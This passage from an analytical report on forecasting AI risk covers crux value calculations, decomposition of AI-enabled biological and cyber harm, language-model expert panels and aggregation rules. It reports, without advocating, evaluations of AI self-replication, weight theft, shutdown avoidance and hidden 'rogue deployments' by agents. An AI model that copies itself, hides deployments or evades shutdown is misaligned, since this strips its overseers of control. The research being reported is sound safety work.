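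$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

VOI is the average distance between the new estimate and the old one, weighted by the chance of each answer:

$$\text{VOI} = P(C)\,D\big(P(U|C)\,\|\,P(U)\big) + (1-P(C))\,D\big(P(U|\neg C)\,\|\,P(U)\big).$$

This equals the expected improvement in a person's log score, which is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened.

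Suppose someone puts the risk at 25% and names an event with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, they will go down to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, they will go up to 29.7%. In base-10 logarithms, which the institute uses, the two distances are about 0.054 and 0.0025, so

$$\text{VOI} \approx 0.2 \times 0.054 + 0.8 \times 0.0025 \approx 0.013.$$

Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would occur would have a VOI of 0.244 for this person, so the crux has about 5% of the maximum value. The institute found roughly similar results, with the median concerned participant's own best crux at 5.3% of the maximum and the median skeptic's at 9.5%.

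Although the crux has only 5% of the maximum value on the logarithmic measure, this person expects it to move their estimate by an average of 7.5 percentage points. The crystal ball would move it by an average of 37.5 points, so the crux has 20% of the maximum value when measured by average movement. The logarithmic figure is lower because that measure puts much more weight on near-certainty, which no event by 2030 is likely to provide.

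### What each camp wanted to know

The table shows some of the questions, with each camp's median probability for the event and the median share of the maximum VOI.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, skeptics | VOI, concerned | VOI, skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
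| Two major powers at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| Top superforecasters are 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0.45% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The camps' expectations differed, in some cases greatly, but they would have learned little about the larger risk from the answers to most of the questions on which they differed. For example, many participants saw no clear link between 4% economic growth and AI danger, and some pointed out that America had grown that fast in the late 1990s.

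For each camp, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like its own members would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues don't think this was mainly deference. If people whose reasoning you trust become worried, they have probably seen something that would worry you too. A skeptic gave a similar reason for the lack of interest in the other side's experts: "They seem to think very differently to me". This is reasonable for one person, but if every superforecaster waits for the others to change their minds, the whole group may keep its view for longer than the evidence justifies.

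### Why the best crux closed so little of the gap

A question can be informative to two people and still leave them as far apart as before. The value of discrimination (VOD) is the expected fall in their disagreement once they know the answer. The institute measures disagreement by how much each person would gain, in log score, by adopting the other's estimate if the other were right. For estimates $a$ and $b$, the sum of the two gains simplifies to

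$$J(a,b) = (a-b)\left(\log\frac{a}{1-a} - \log\frac{b}{1-b}\right).$$

In other words, it is the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log-odds. If $J_0$ is the disagreement now, and $J_C$ and $J_{\neg C}$ are the disagreements after each answer, then

$$\text{VOD} = J_0 - \big[\bar{p}\,J_C + (1-\bar{p})\,J_{\neg C}\big].$$

Here $\bar{p}$ is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the crux, which the institute finds by multiplying their odds and taking the square root. A crux is convergent if its VOD is positive, meaning its answer should bring the two closer, and divergent if its VOD is negative, meaning its answer should push them apart.

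The best convergent crux was the question about evaluators, which named ARC Evals (now METR) or any project with similar aims. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated VOD for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The median pair on this question was Blake and Yael (both aliases).

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
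| Risk estimate at the start | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk estimate if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk estimate if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The compromise probability is 22.2%, and the expected fall in disagreement is 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues translate this into a gap shrinking from 22.7 to 21.48 points. They seem to have taken 5.35% off the gap in points, although that percentage applies to the logarithmic measure. Weighting the last two gaps in the table directly gives 21.7, a fall of about one point. The difference between 21.48 and 21.7 is trivial here.

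Whatever the evaluators found, Blake and Yael would not both move toward a middle position. If the evaluators found the abilities, the two would disagree more, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly more so. The expected convergence comes from the more likely case, in which the evaluators find nothing and Yael becomes slightly less worried.

The fall is small for a reason that applies to any crux. If Blake and Yael gave the event the same probability, the expected gap in points would not change at all, because each person's expected future estimate equals their present one. Convergence in points can come only from disagreement about how likely the event is. Write $p_Y$ and $p_B$ for their two probabilities, $y_1$ and $y_0$ for Yael's estimates after a yes and a no, and $b_1$ and $b_0$ for Blake's. The expected change in the gap is

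$$(\bar{p}-p_Y)(y_1-y_0) - (\bar{p}-p_B)(b_1-b_0).$$

For this pair, the first part is $(0.222 - 0.315) \times 11.1$, or about −1.0 point, and the second is close to zero.

A strong convergent crux therefore needs people who disagree sharply about whether something will happen soon but agree about what it would mean. Another pair, Riley, who was concerned, and Flint, a skeptic, came closer to this. Riley gave the evaluators' finding a 55% chance and Flint gave it 1%, and the institute expected the answer to remove 23% of their disagreement. The question was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, but it had no value for many others, and a few would have ended up further apart.

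The strongest divergent crux resolving by 2030 was whether AI safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. Riley put the risk at 30%, and would go down to 15% if they did and up to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, the skeptic in the median pair, put it at one in a billion and would not move either way. Because Claire thought the researchers were very unlikely to halve their estimates, the compromise probability that they would was only about 5%. Riley would therefore most likely become more worried, so the expected gap grew from 30 to about 33 percentage points.

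### Agreement over a thousand years

The camps agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought AI would very likely surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned. But they differed on when AI would displace people as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, with three of the eleven skeptics answering "never".

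Skeptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. An AI that could do more than 95% of mental work might still leave many important tasks to people, much as has happened with self-driving cars. Machines might master physical work much later than mental work. Societies might also decide not to use powerful AI widely; the median skeptic gave this a 20% chance, and the median concerned participant 4%.

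The institute then asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, a population drop of more than half, or median well-being below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies a 40% chance of a bad outcome for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. The headline idea of 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) was that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. Many of the skeptics described themselves as concerned about the risks of advanced AI, and one said that "a 1% risk is a high risk."

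But the two camps were partly agreeing about different disasters. For the years before 2100, the institute also asked about each outcome separately. The skeptics' medians add up to about 6.5% for very low well-being and less than 0.1% for extinction. The concerned group's add up to 3% and 15.5%. Someone who fears a surveillance state and someone who fears extinction can give the same total while expecting different things from AI. The figures for later centuries combine all the outcomes, so they can't show whether this difference persists.

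The two groups' median probabilities that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity by 2100 were 32% and 1%, so their dispute went beyond whether a few people would survive in remote places.

### Different starting assumptions and Aumann's theorem

The last explanation was that the camps disagreed about more than AI. Skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when a more intelligent species arrived. Both agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but each thought the other side was making the extraordinary claim.

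One concerned participant described a related difference as one between "default-success" and "default-failure" reasoning. A skeptic lists the things that must all go wrong for humanity to die out. If there are five, each with a 50% chance given the ones before, the risk is about 3%. A concerned participant lists the things that must all go right for humanity to survive. Five of those with the same odds put the risk at about 97%, and the arithmetic is correct in both cases.

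The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that some disagreements of this kind can't last among ideally rational people. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* gives the conditions and notes that many people doubt how well they fit practical disputes. Those who disagree must start with identical prior probabilities (their beliefs before seeing any evidence) and update by Bayes' rule. Each must also know the others' current estimates, know that the others know, and so on. Their estimates must then be the same, even if they have seen different evidence, because each person's estimate reveals something about what they know.

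The collaboration fairly well met the condition about sharing estimates, since participants posted their forecasts and reasons for one another. Their continued disagreement suggests that they had different priors, didn't treat one another as rational, or both. One skeptic reasoned as the theorem suggests and doubled a very low estimate because most people's were higher, citing the "Wisdom of the crowds". Most of the others gave their opponents' estimates little weight.

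Different priors can keep two people far apart for a long time, but strong enough evidence would bring them closer. Suppose two people start at the final medians of 20% and 0.12% and agree exactly on what each new fact means. If the new facts together are 10,000 times more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in a safe one, their estimates rise to 99.96% and 92%. Discussion alone rarely supplies evidence that strong. Rosenberg and colleagues say the participants began with different priors and learned few new facts about the future of AI from reading one another's comments.

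People can argue about priors, because a starting assumption often rests on a fact that someone can look up. The concerned participant who went from 22.9% to 17.5% had been relying partly on what *Homo sapiens* did to other human species, and found that the record was less bleak than they had thought. The institute did not search for such cases systematically, and finding more of them might have been more useful than asking another question about 2030.

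### Objections to the project

With eleven people in each camp, a single participant can change a median. The researchers tested their rankings of cruxes by repeatedly drawing new groups of eleven at random from the same participants. The concerned group's top cruxes stayed near the top, but the order of the skeptics' cruxes was mostly noise after the first few. Rosenberg and colleagues defend the small groups on the grounds that they spent a long time with each person. They also acknowledge that people within each camp disagreed so much that the project may have measured many views rather than two.

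Recruitment is a more serious problem. The institute found its concerned participants largely through Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism movement, so they probably shared assumptions that other worried experts would reject. It recruited this way partly because critics had complained that XPT lacked people able to make the best case for AI risk. That is a reasonable way to choose participants for a debate, but it makes the results a poor guide to the views of AI experts in general. Open Philanthropy's researchers would also have decided whether AI had "caused" a catastrophe, an odd role for an organisation that had helped choose one side.

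Rosenberg and colleagues had no control group, so they have to rely on participants' own explanations to separate the effect of news from the effect of argument. This weakness matters less for their main finding than it would if they claimed that the protocol brought the camps together.

VOI and VOD depend on people correctly predicting how they will react to events, and the participants weren't good at it. Most concerned participants said that new AI policies would barely change their risk estimates, but several then lowered them substantially because of interest in AI policy. When asked how high the risk would be if two escalating AI disasters happened, the concerned group gave a median estimate of 37% when they had ten minutes to answer and 17% when they had an hour. Individual answers with an hour ranged from 6% to 90%. The real effect of a crux could therefore easily be several times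 larger or smaller than the institute's figure.

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that future collaborations use a smaller group of people who work well together, give them more time and research help, and let them meet in person. They also invited others to look for better cruxes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* contains the code and the participants' forecasts under their aliases, so anyone can rerun the analysis.

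### The cruxes in late 2026

At least one of the questions has now effectively been answered. The question was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving one of a short list of famous mathematical problems, including the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. One of these was the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof in November 2026 that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certifies that the proof is correct, based on a step-by-step computer check. To resolve the question formally, a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy has to confirm that the key pieces came from an AI.

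The skeptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, so the skeptics made the better forecast if the panel agrees. Based on their 2023 answers, neither group should now be much more worried. The skeptics' median risk estimate was 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's was 20% if it did and 23.75% if it didn't. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether they have reacted as they predicted.

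The question about evaluators is still the more important one, and the evidence has been moving towards a yes. A yes requires an AI that can plan its own replication, acquire resources, and avoid shutdown "in the wild". The British government's AI Security Institute tested similar abilities with a set of tasks called RepliBench, which also covered stealing the model's own weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI). It found that the five models it tested were not yet a credible threat. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 kinds of task. But the models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

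More recent models have gone further. Landymore, in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, reports that the research group Palisade got AI models to copy themselves onto other machines without human help. METR, the evaluator named in the original question, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the companies' internal agents plausibly had both the ability and a reason to set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge. But according to Futurism, METR also judged that agents from February and March 2026 could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active company investigation.

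That falls short of the third condition, since an AI that a determined company can find and switch off hasn't evaded shutdown. The condition is also vague. An AI that rents servers under several names, so that one copy survives when another goes down, might count as avoiding shutdown, and so might one that breaks into a well-defended data centre, which is far harder. One skeptic foresaw this problem in 2023, warning that AI might have the three abilities only in a "Yes, but only barely" form. If evaluators announce such a result, the camps could spend years arguing about whether it was what they had meant.

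A yes would not necessarily bring people's estimates closer together. If Blake and Yael now both thought it 60% likely, their 2023 answers would put them at 0.21% and 26.1%, further apart than when they started. For the groups, a yes would raise the skeptics' median estimate tenfold to 1% and leave the concerned group's at 25%. That would narrow the gap by about 40% in log-odds, but only from 24.9 to 24 in percentage points.

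### Common ground without a joint test

Other opponents have since looked for agreement without trying to measure it. In late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, who had written the "AI 2027" scenario of very rapid progress, published the essay *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had argued in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI's effects would spread slowly. Both sides agreed that AI would behave much like other technologies until it became far more capable than it was then, but that AI able to do essentially everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They also agreed that nobody had solved the problem of aligning AI with human intentions, and that companies should be more open about what they are building.

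This resembles the 2023 finding that both camps expected powerful AI by 2100. People who disagree about what will happen can accept the same "if" statements, and they can support the same precautions for different reasons. For a government deciding whether to require more openness from AI companies, that agreement may be more useful than slightly closer probability estimates. But the essay isn't an adversarial collaboration in the strict sense, because it lists shared positions without specifying how far any particular result should move either side.

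## Breaking catastrophe into steps: AI-enabled biological and cyber harm

People who reject each other's forecasts may still accept the same "if" statements, as the two sides of the "AI 2027" debate did. Decomposition builds a forecast from such statements. It splits a question about a remote outcome into a series of steps, estimates the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the results. Nuclear engineers have long estimated accident risk this way. Since 2025, researchers have used versions of the method to estimate how much AI could help people carry out biological or cyber attacks. On the biological questions, the answers of domain experts and superforecasters were much closer to each other than they usually are on AI catastrophe. Either the decomposition or the choice of subject could explain this.

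### How differences multiply

If a disaster requires three events, $A$, $B$ and $C$, its probability is

$$P(A)\times P(B\mid A)\times P(C\mid A, B).$$

Suppose Nadia and Tom estimate the chance that a criminal gang extorts money from a particular company.

| Step | Nadia | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| The gang gets into the company's network | 60% | 30% |
| Having got in, it takes control of important systems | 50% | 25% |
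| Once it has control, the company pays | 40% | 20% |
| All three | 12% | 1.5% |

Two people who differ by a factor of two at each of three steps differ by a factor of eight at the end. The same arithmetic can produce the gap between the camps in the 2023 collaboration from estimates that don't sound extreme at any step. Someone who gives 63% at each of three steps ends up at 25%, and someone who gives 10% at each ends up at 0.1%.

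Nadia's estimates are higher than Tom's at every step. If hers were higher at some steps and lower at others, the differences would partly cancel. With three twofold differences in random directions, the typical final gap is about a factor of 3.3 ($2^{\sqrt{3}}$) instead of eight. Disputes about AI risk are probably closer to the case of Nadia and Tom, since XPT participants who gave high estimates for one kind of catastrophe tended to give high estimates for the others. Cancelling can also hide a dispute. If one person multiplies 60% by 20% and another multiplies 20% by 60%, they both get 12% even though they disagree about both steps.

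The later answers have to be conditional on success at the earlier steps, because steps often share a cause. Suppose half of all gangs are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the rest succeed 10% of the time. The average chance at each step is 50%, and multiplying three of those gives 12.5%. But the true chance of completing all three steps is $(0.9^3 + 0.1^3)/2$, or 36.5%, because a gang that gets past the first step is probably a skilled one. Multiplying the averages therefore underestimates the risk, and adding steps makes the error worse.

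A chain also covers only one route to disaster. If any of several independent routes would be enough, and route $j$ has probability $p_j$, the combined probability is

$$1-\prod_j (1-p_j).$$

Three routes with a 1.5% chance each give a combined chance of about 4.4%. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out the approach of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, uses both rules. For simplicity, it leaves out routes that nobody has thought of.

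### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Participants then said how their answers would change if language models reached certain levels of ability, and if companies and governments adopted safeguards. This split the risk into only two steps, what AI can do and whether an epidemic follows.

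| Assumption | Median expert's risk for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on orders of synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

By these medians, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. Oddly, the risk rose slightly more if an AI scored well on the test than if half of all non-experts could make a virus, which sounds far more dangerous. The difference may be noise. Experts may also have assumed that an AI with such a score could do other dangerous things, or they may have raised their estimates roughly fivefold for any alarming scenario.

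The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports similar results for superforecasters and experts. Both groups also underestimated how soon AI would match the virologists. Most participants thought this would not happen until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

A forecaster who gives an outcome a 1.5% chance if some event happens should move to about 1.5% when the event does happen. A later survey suggests that forecasters did not. After o3's result, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists almost the same question about 2028 in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the median was still 0.3%. These were not necessarily the same people, and some may have expected safeguards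 to work. Still, the conditional estimates seem to predict poorly what forecasters would believe once the condition was met, a weakness that also affected the cruxes in the 2023 collaboration.

The 77 forecasters' answers also varied widely around the median. The middle half ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. That is almost as large as the gap between the medians of the concerned and skeptical camps in 2023, even though experts and superforecasters supposedly agree on this question.

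Parry and colleagues then gave their forecasters evidence from a randomised trial that had tested whether access to language models helped 153 novices with laboratory work.

| Novices who completed all three core tasks | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| With the internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| With the internet and language models | 27% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters came closest and virologists did worst, but no difference between groups was statistically significant. The trial used models from mid-2025, so its result may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026.

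Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the result, saw one another's forecasts and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of forecasts narrowed notably. Parry and colleagues credit both the trial result and other people's forecasts, but everyone saw both, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Measuring the range in percentage points could also explain part of the narrowing, since the range shrinks on that scale whenever everyone's estimate falls.

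The forecasters did agree on which way future evidence should move their estimates. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median risk estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. This is close to the advance commitment that an adversarial collaboration requires, and repeating the trial would show whether they keep to it.

### One author's chain and eleven reviewers

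*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, models epidemics started deliberately by a lone attacker or a very small group. It uses a longer chain of six factors, from the number of people who might be able to attempt an attack to the number of deaths. Six subject specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates.

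| Chance of such an epidemic in a year | Baseline | If AI passes two capability thresholds, with no new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Median reviewer | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |

The brackets give 90% ranges. Righetti expects AI to multiply the risk by almost seven, and the reviewers expect it to do so by six. The median expert in the study by Williams and colleagues expected comparable advances to multiply the risk by four or five.

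These results are less independent than they look. Righetti also worked on the earlier study, and the GovAI report drew on data from a forecasting survey. More importantly, the report the reviewers read already contained an estimate for every factor. Someone who reads "0.15%" and has no strong view of their own will probably write down something close to it. The review would have been a stronger check if the reviewers had estimated the six factors before seeing Righetti's numbers.

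### Two cyber panels

SaferAI has used IDEA to make estimates for individual steps in a cyberattack. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour online pilot about one step: whether a criminal group that has got into a large company's systems can successfully create and deploy its malware. The organisers told the experts that the chance without AI was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters, and then showed them five puzzles from a cybersecurity benchmark in order of difficulty. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the chance of success if the group had an AI that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder. They had seven and a half minutes to answer alone, five minutes to discuss and two and a half minutes to answer again.

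Seven experts completed the questions. They thought the AI models of the time raised the chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%. Murray and colleagues left out the responses of two experts who had misread the question. On the easiest puzzle, one expert answered 75% before the discussion and 30% after it. No one else had answered above 35%, so the 75% was probably a slip of the kind that IDEA had caught in work on the Great Barrier Reef.

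The discussion had a stranger effect on the harder puzzles. The organisers had split the experts into two groups, mainly to keep each one small, and had separated colleagues from the same organisation. The raw estimates for the fourth puzzle show the effect.

| | First estimates | Second estimates | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% | 51.7% → 58.3% |
| Group B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% | 33.5% → 33% |

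Disagreement almost disappeared within each group, so someone watching only one of them would have concluded that discussion had produced a consensus. But the gap between the groups grew from 18 to 25 percentage points, and the standard deviation across all five people rose from about 11 points to 12.5.

Each group had settled on a different argument. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so an AI able to solve such hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real attacks are much messier than puzzles, so the same AI would add little. This is a crux in the sense of the 2023 collaboration, and a joint session might have shown whether the groups still disagreed about it after hearing each other's arguments. With so few people, part of the gap is surely due to chance, but a panel that works in separate groups can become more divided even as the members of each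 group come to agree.

The larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), modelled nine kinds of attack. Human experts worked on only one, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business, because each round required 50 sets of estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine took part. Superforecasters ran the discussion between the two rounds.

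This time the discussion brought the experts' estimates somewhat closer together. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, found that a measure of relative spread fell by about a quarter between the two rounds, from 0.73 to 0.55. As in the pilot, there were no known answers and no control group, so the study can't show whether the discussion made the estimates better.

The experts often argued about people rather than technology. Some thought AI would bring in many new attackers. Others replied that the main barrier to joining the ransomware business was gaining the trust of other criminals, which AI doesn't supply. They also disagreed about whether an AI that was good at programming would be good at negotiating a ransom, and an overall estimate would have hidden both disputes.

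Estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the cost of an attack, varied much more than estimates of probabilities, probably partly because probabilities can't exceed 100%. But when the estimates are multiplied together, a factor with no upper limit can dominate the result, so a panel may agree closely on how likely each step of an attack is to work and still disagree widely about the total damage.

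### Panels of language models

Since human panels are slow and expensive, researchers have tried asking language models to play the experts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes an early version, in which 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini estimated the chance of various events over several rounds. The panel was better calibrated than the forecasting platform Metaculus, though only on a subset of questions the researchers had selected.

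Lorenz and Fritz give each of five copies of a model a different professional profile, such as malware analyst or compliance officer. The copies then go through an ordinary Delphi, in which another copy writes the summary between rounds, and the researchers take the average or median of the final estimates. Rerunning SaferAI's ransomware questions took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 or $76 with Claude Opus 4.1.

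Nobody knows the true values of the quantities in these risk models, so Lorenz and Fritz tested the panels on known values, the scores of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one score at a time and had the panel estimate it from the rest. For the two main models, the estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, whereas guessing the average of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Accuracy collapsed when the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, so the panels were using more than patterns in the numbers.

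That is good evidence that the models can estimate benchmark scores, but weak evidence for the Delphi procedure, because the test used one round with no feedback. Estimating one agent's score from a list of similar agents is also much easier than estimating how many criminals will start using ransomware.

In one case, feedback made an estimate worse. The briefing for the ransomware study gave an average payment of $550,000 among victims who pay, and put the share who pay at 30%. The human experts started from $550,000. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. In the Claude panel, the one exception began at $575,000, then dropped to $275,000 after the summary showed that its estimate was far above the others. Human Delphis have the same known problem, in which members give up a better answer to move towards the majority. When Lorenz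 and Fritz reworded the question, every simulated expert started close to $550,000. An inexpensive trial run with simulated experts could help organisers find ambiguous questions before human experts spend time on them.

Simulated panels are much less useful for studying disagreement. On the ransomware questions, the measure of spread ended at 0.55 for the humans, 0.19 for the Claude panel and 0.08 for the GPT panel. The professional profiles added little diversity. Estimates from different profiles on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after feedback. Estimates from the same profile on different models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and 4.4 after feedback. Organisers would therefore get more variety by using several companies' models than by adding more profiles.

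Whether a simulated panel's estimates are higher or lower than those of human experts can depend on the model. SaferAI's simulated experts, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave probabilities within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of some quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences could make their estimate of the total increase in risk more than ten times lower. In Lorenz and Fritz's panels, the median estimate of the number of ransomware groups with access to the most capable AI was 27 for GPT-5.1 and 175 for Claude Opus 4.1, compared with 30 for the human experts.

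On existential risk, the models' agreement would be misleading. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of the 1,321 researchers. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk concludes that the answers probably echo what people have written. A panel of such models would make the dispute over AI risk look nearly settled. It could list the main arguments on each side, but it could not show how many people find each one convincing.

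*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, suggests that simulated experts might replace or supplement human ones, but recommends using them only within a structured process such as Delphi. It leaves open whether superforecasters can usefully estimate technical links, such as how much a particular AI ability would help with one step of a cyberattack.

### Whether the chain causes the agreement

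The biological forecasts don't show that decomposition brings groups together, because experts and superforecasters also gave similar answers to the baseline question, before anyone had broken the problem into steps. Williams reports that in the XPT, superforecasters gave a natural pathogen a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, and biorisk experts gave it 0.85%. The two groups answered this single, remote question without breaking it into steps, and agreed on it more closely than on almost anything else.

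Breaking a question into steps hasn't always produced agreement either. Righetti points out that experts have reached very different conclusions from similar models, citing two estimates of the risk of nuclear terrorism and the dispute between Fouchier and Klotz over laboratory accidents. The SaferAI pilot covered only one step in one chain of events, with a precise scenario and a shared starting figure, yet its two groups ended up 25 points apart on the fourth puzzle.

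The shared starting figures may explain some of the agreement. SaferAI's experts all began from 25%, and Righetti's reviewers were all given the same report. Giving everyone the same baseline is sensible when it comes from good data, but it will pull estimates together whether or not the data are good.

Misuse is probably also an easier subject to agree on. Epidemics, laboratory accidents and ransomware attacks have all happened before, and nobody doubts that people sometimes want to cause harm. The forecasts covered a single year in the near future and a threshold of 100,000 deaths, whereas the AI-catastrophe questions run to 2100 and require the death of a tenth of humanity. To separate the effect of the subject from that of the method, researchers could randomly assign experts and superforecasters to answer either one overall question or a chain of questions about the steps, for both misuse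 and loss of control, but none of these studies did so.

### Chains for loss of control

Loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and people can't stop them, is much harder to divide into steps. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) finds no established way to break it into quantifiable steps. Precedents are lacking, and tests of whether AI systems are inclined to behave this way are too immature to supply the numbers.

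The main attempt so far is the Forecasting Research Institute's "conditional trees" project. Experts sketched networks of earlier events that would make an AI catastrophe more or less likely, such as developers shutting down an AI system because it was seeking power. According to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), the project ran from May 2022 to October 2023 and involved 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters. It aimed to find informative questions, much like the search for cruxes, and not to multiply probabilities along a chain into an overall estimate or to bring two camps together. Ten of the resulting questions are open for public forecasts on Metaculus, with an end date of 2100.

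The 2023 collaboration allows a rough test with a two-step chain. The concerned and skeptical camps gave almost the same chance (88% and 90%) that AI would surpass people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100. If an AI catastrophe requires such AI, dividing each camp's estimate of catastrophe by these figures gives the chance of catastrophe once such AI exists, which is about 23% for the concerned camp and 0.13% for the skeptics. These estimates are still about 170 times apart, slightly further than before, so the step on which the camps agree explains none of the gap. A longer chain would have to divide up what happens after such AI arrives: whether it pursues goals that people didn't intend, whether anyone notices in time, and whether they can stop it. Researchers can already run limited tests of the first two steps on existing systems, but the camps have yet to agree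 on what such tests show.

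## Combining the estimates

In the Great Barrier Reef study, averaging people's estimates reduced error more than discussion did. A combined estimate may be more accurate than most of the estimates behind it, but producing it doesn't reduce the disagreement among the people who gave them. Aggregation can therefore help a government that has to act while the two camps on AI risk are still arguing.

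The rule for combining estimates hardly matters when they are close together, but when they differ by a factor of more than a hundred, changing the rule can change the result as much as changing the panel.

### Three averages and two camps

If $n$ people give probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the arithmetic mean is

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i.$$

With the estimates in order, the median of an even number of them is halfway between the two middle ones:

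$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(p_{(n/2)} + p_{(n/2+1)}\right).$$

The geometric mean of odds, $g$, comes from turning each probability into odds, multiplying them all together and taking the $n$th root:

$$\frac{g}{1-g} = \left(\prod_i \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}.$$

This is the same as averaging the log-odds.

Take a simplified version of the final estimates in the 2023 collaboration, with 11 people at 20% and 11 at 0.12%.

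| Rule | 11 against 11 | One concerned person joins the skeptics | One skeptic joins the concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10.1% | 9.2% | 11.0% |
| Median | 10.1% | 0.12% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | 1.3% | 2.2% |

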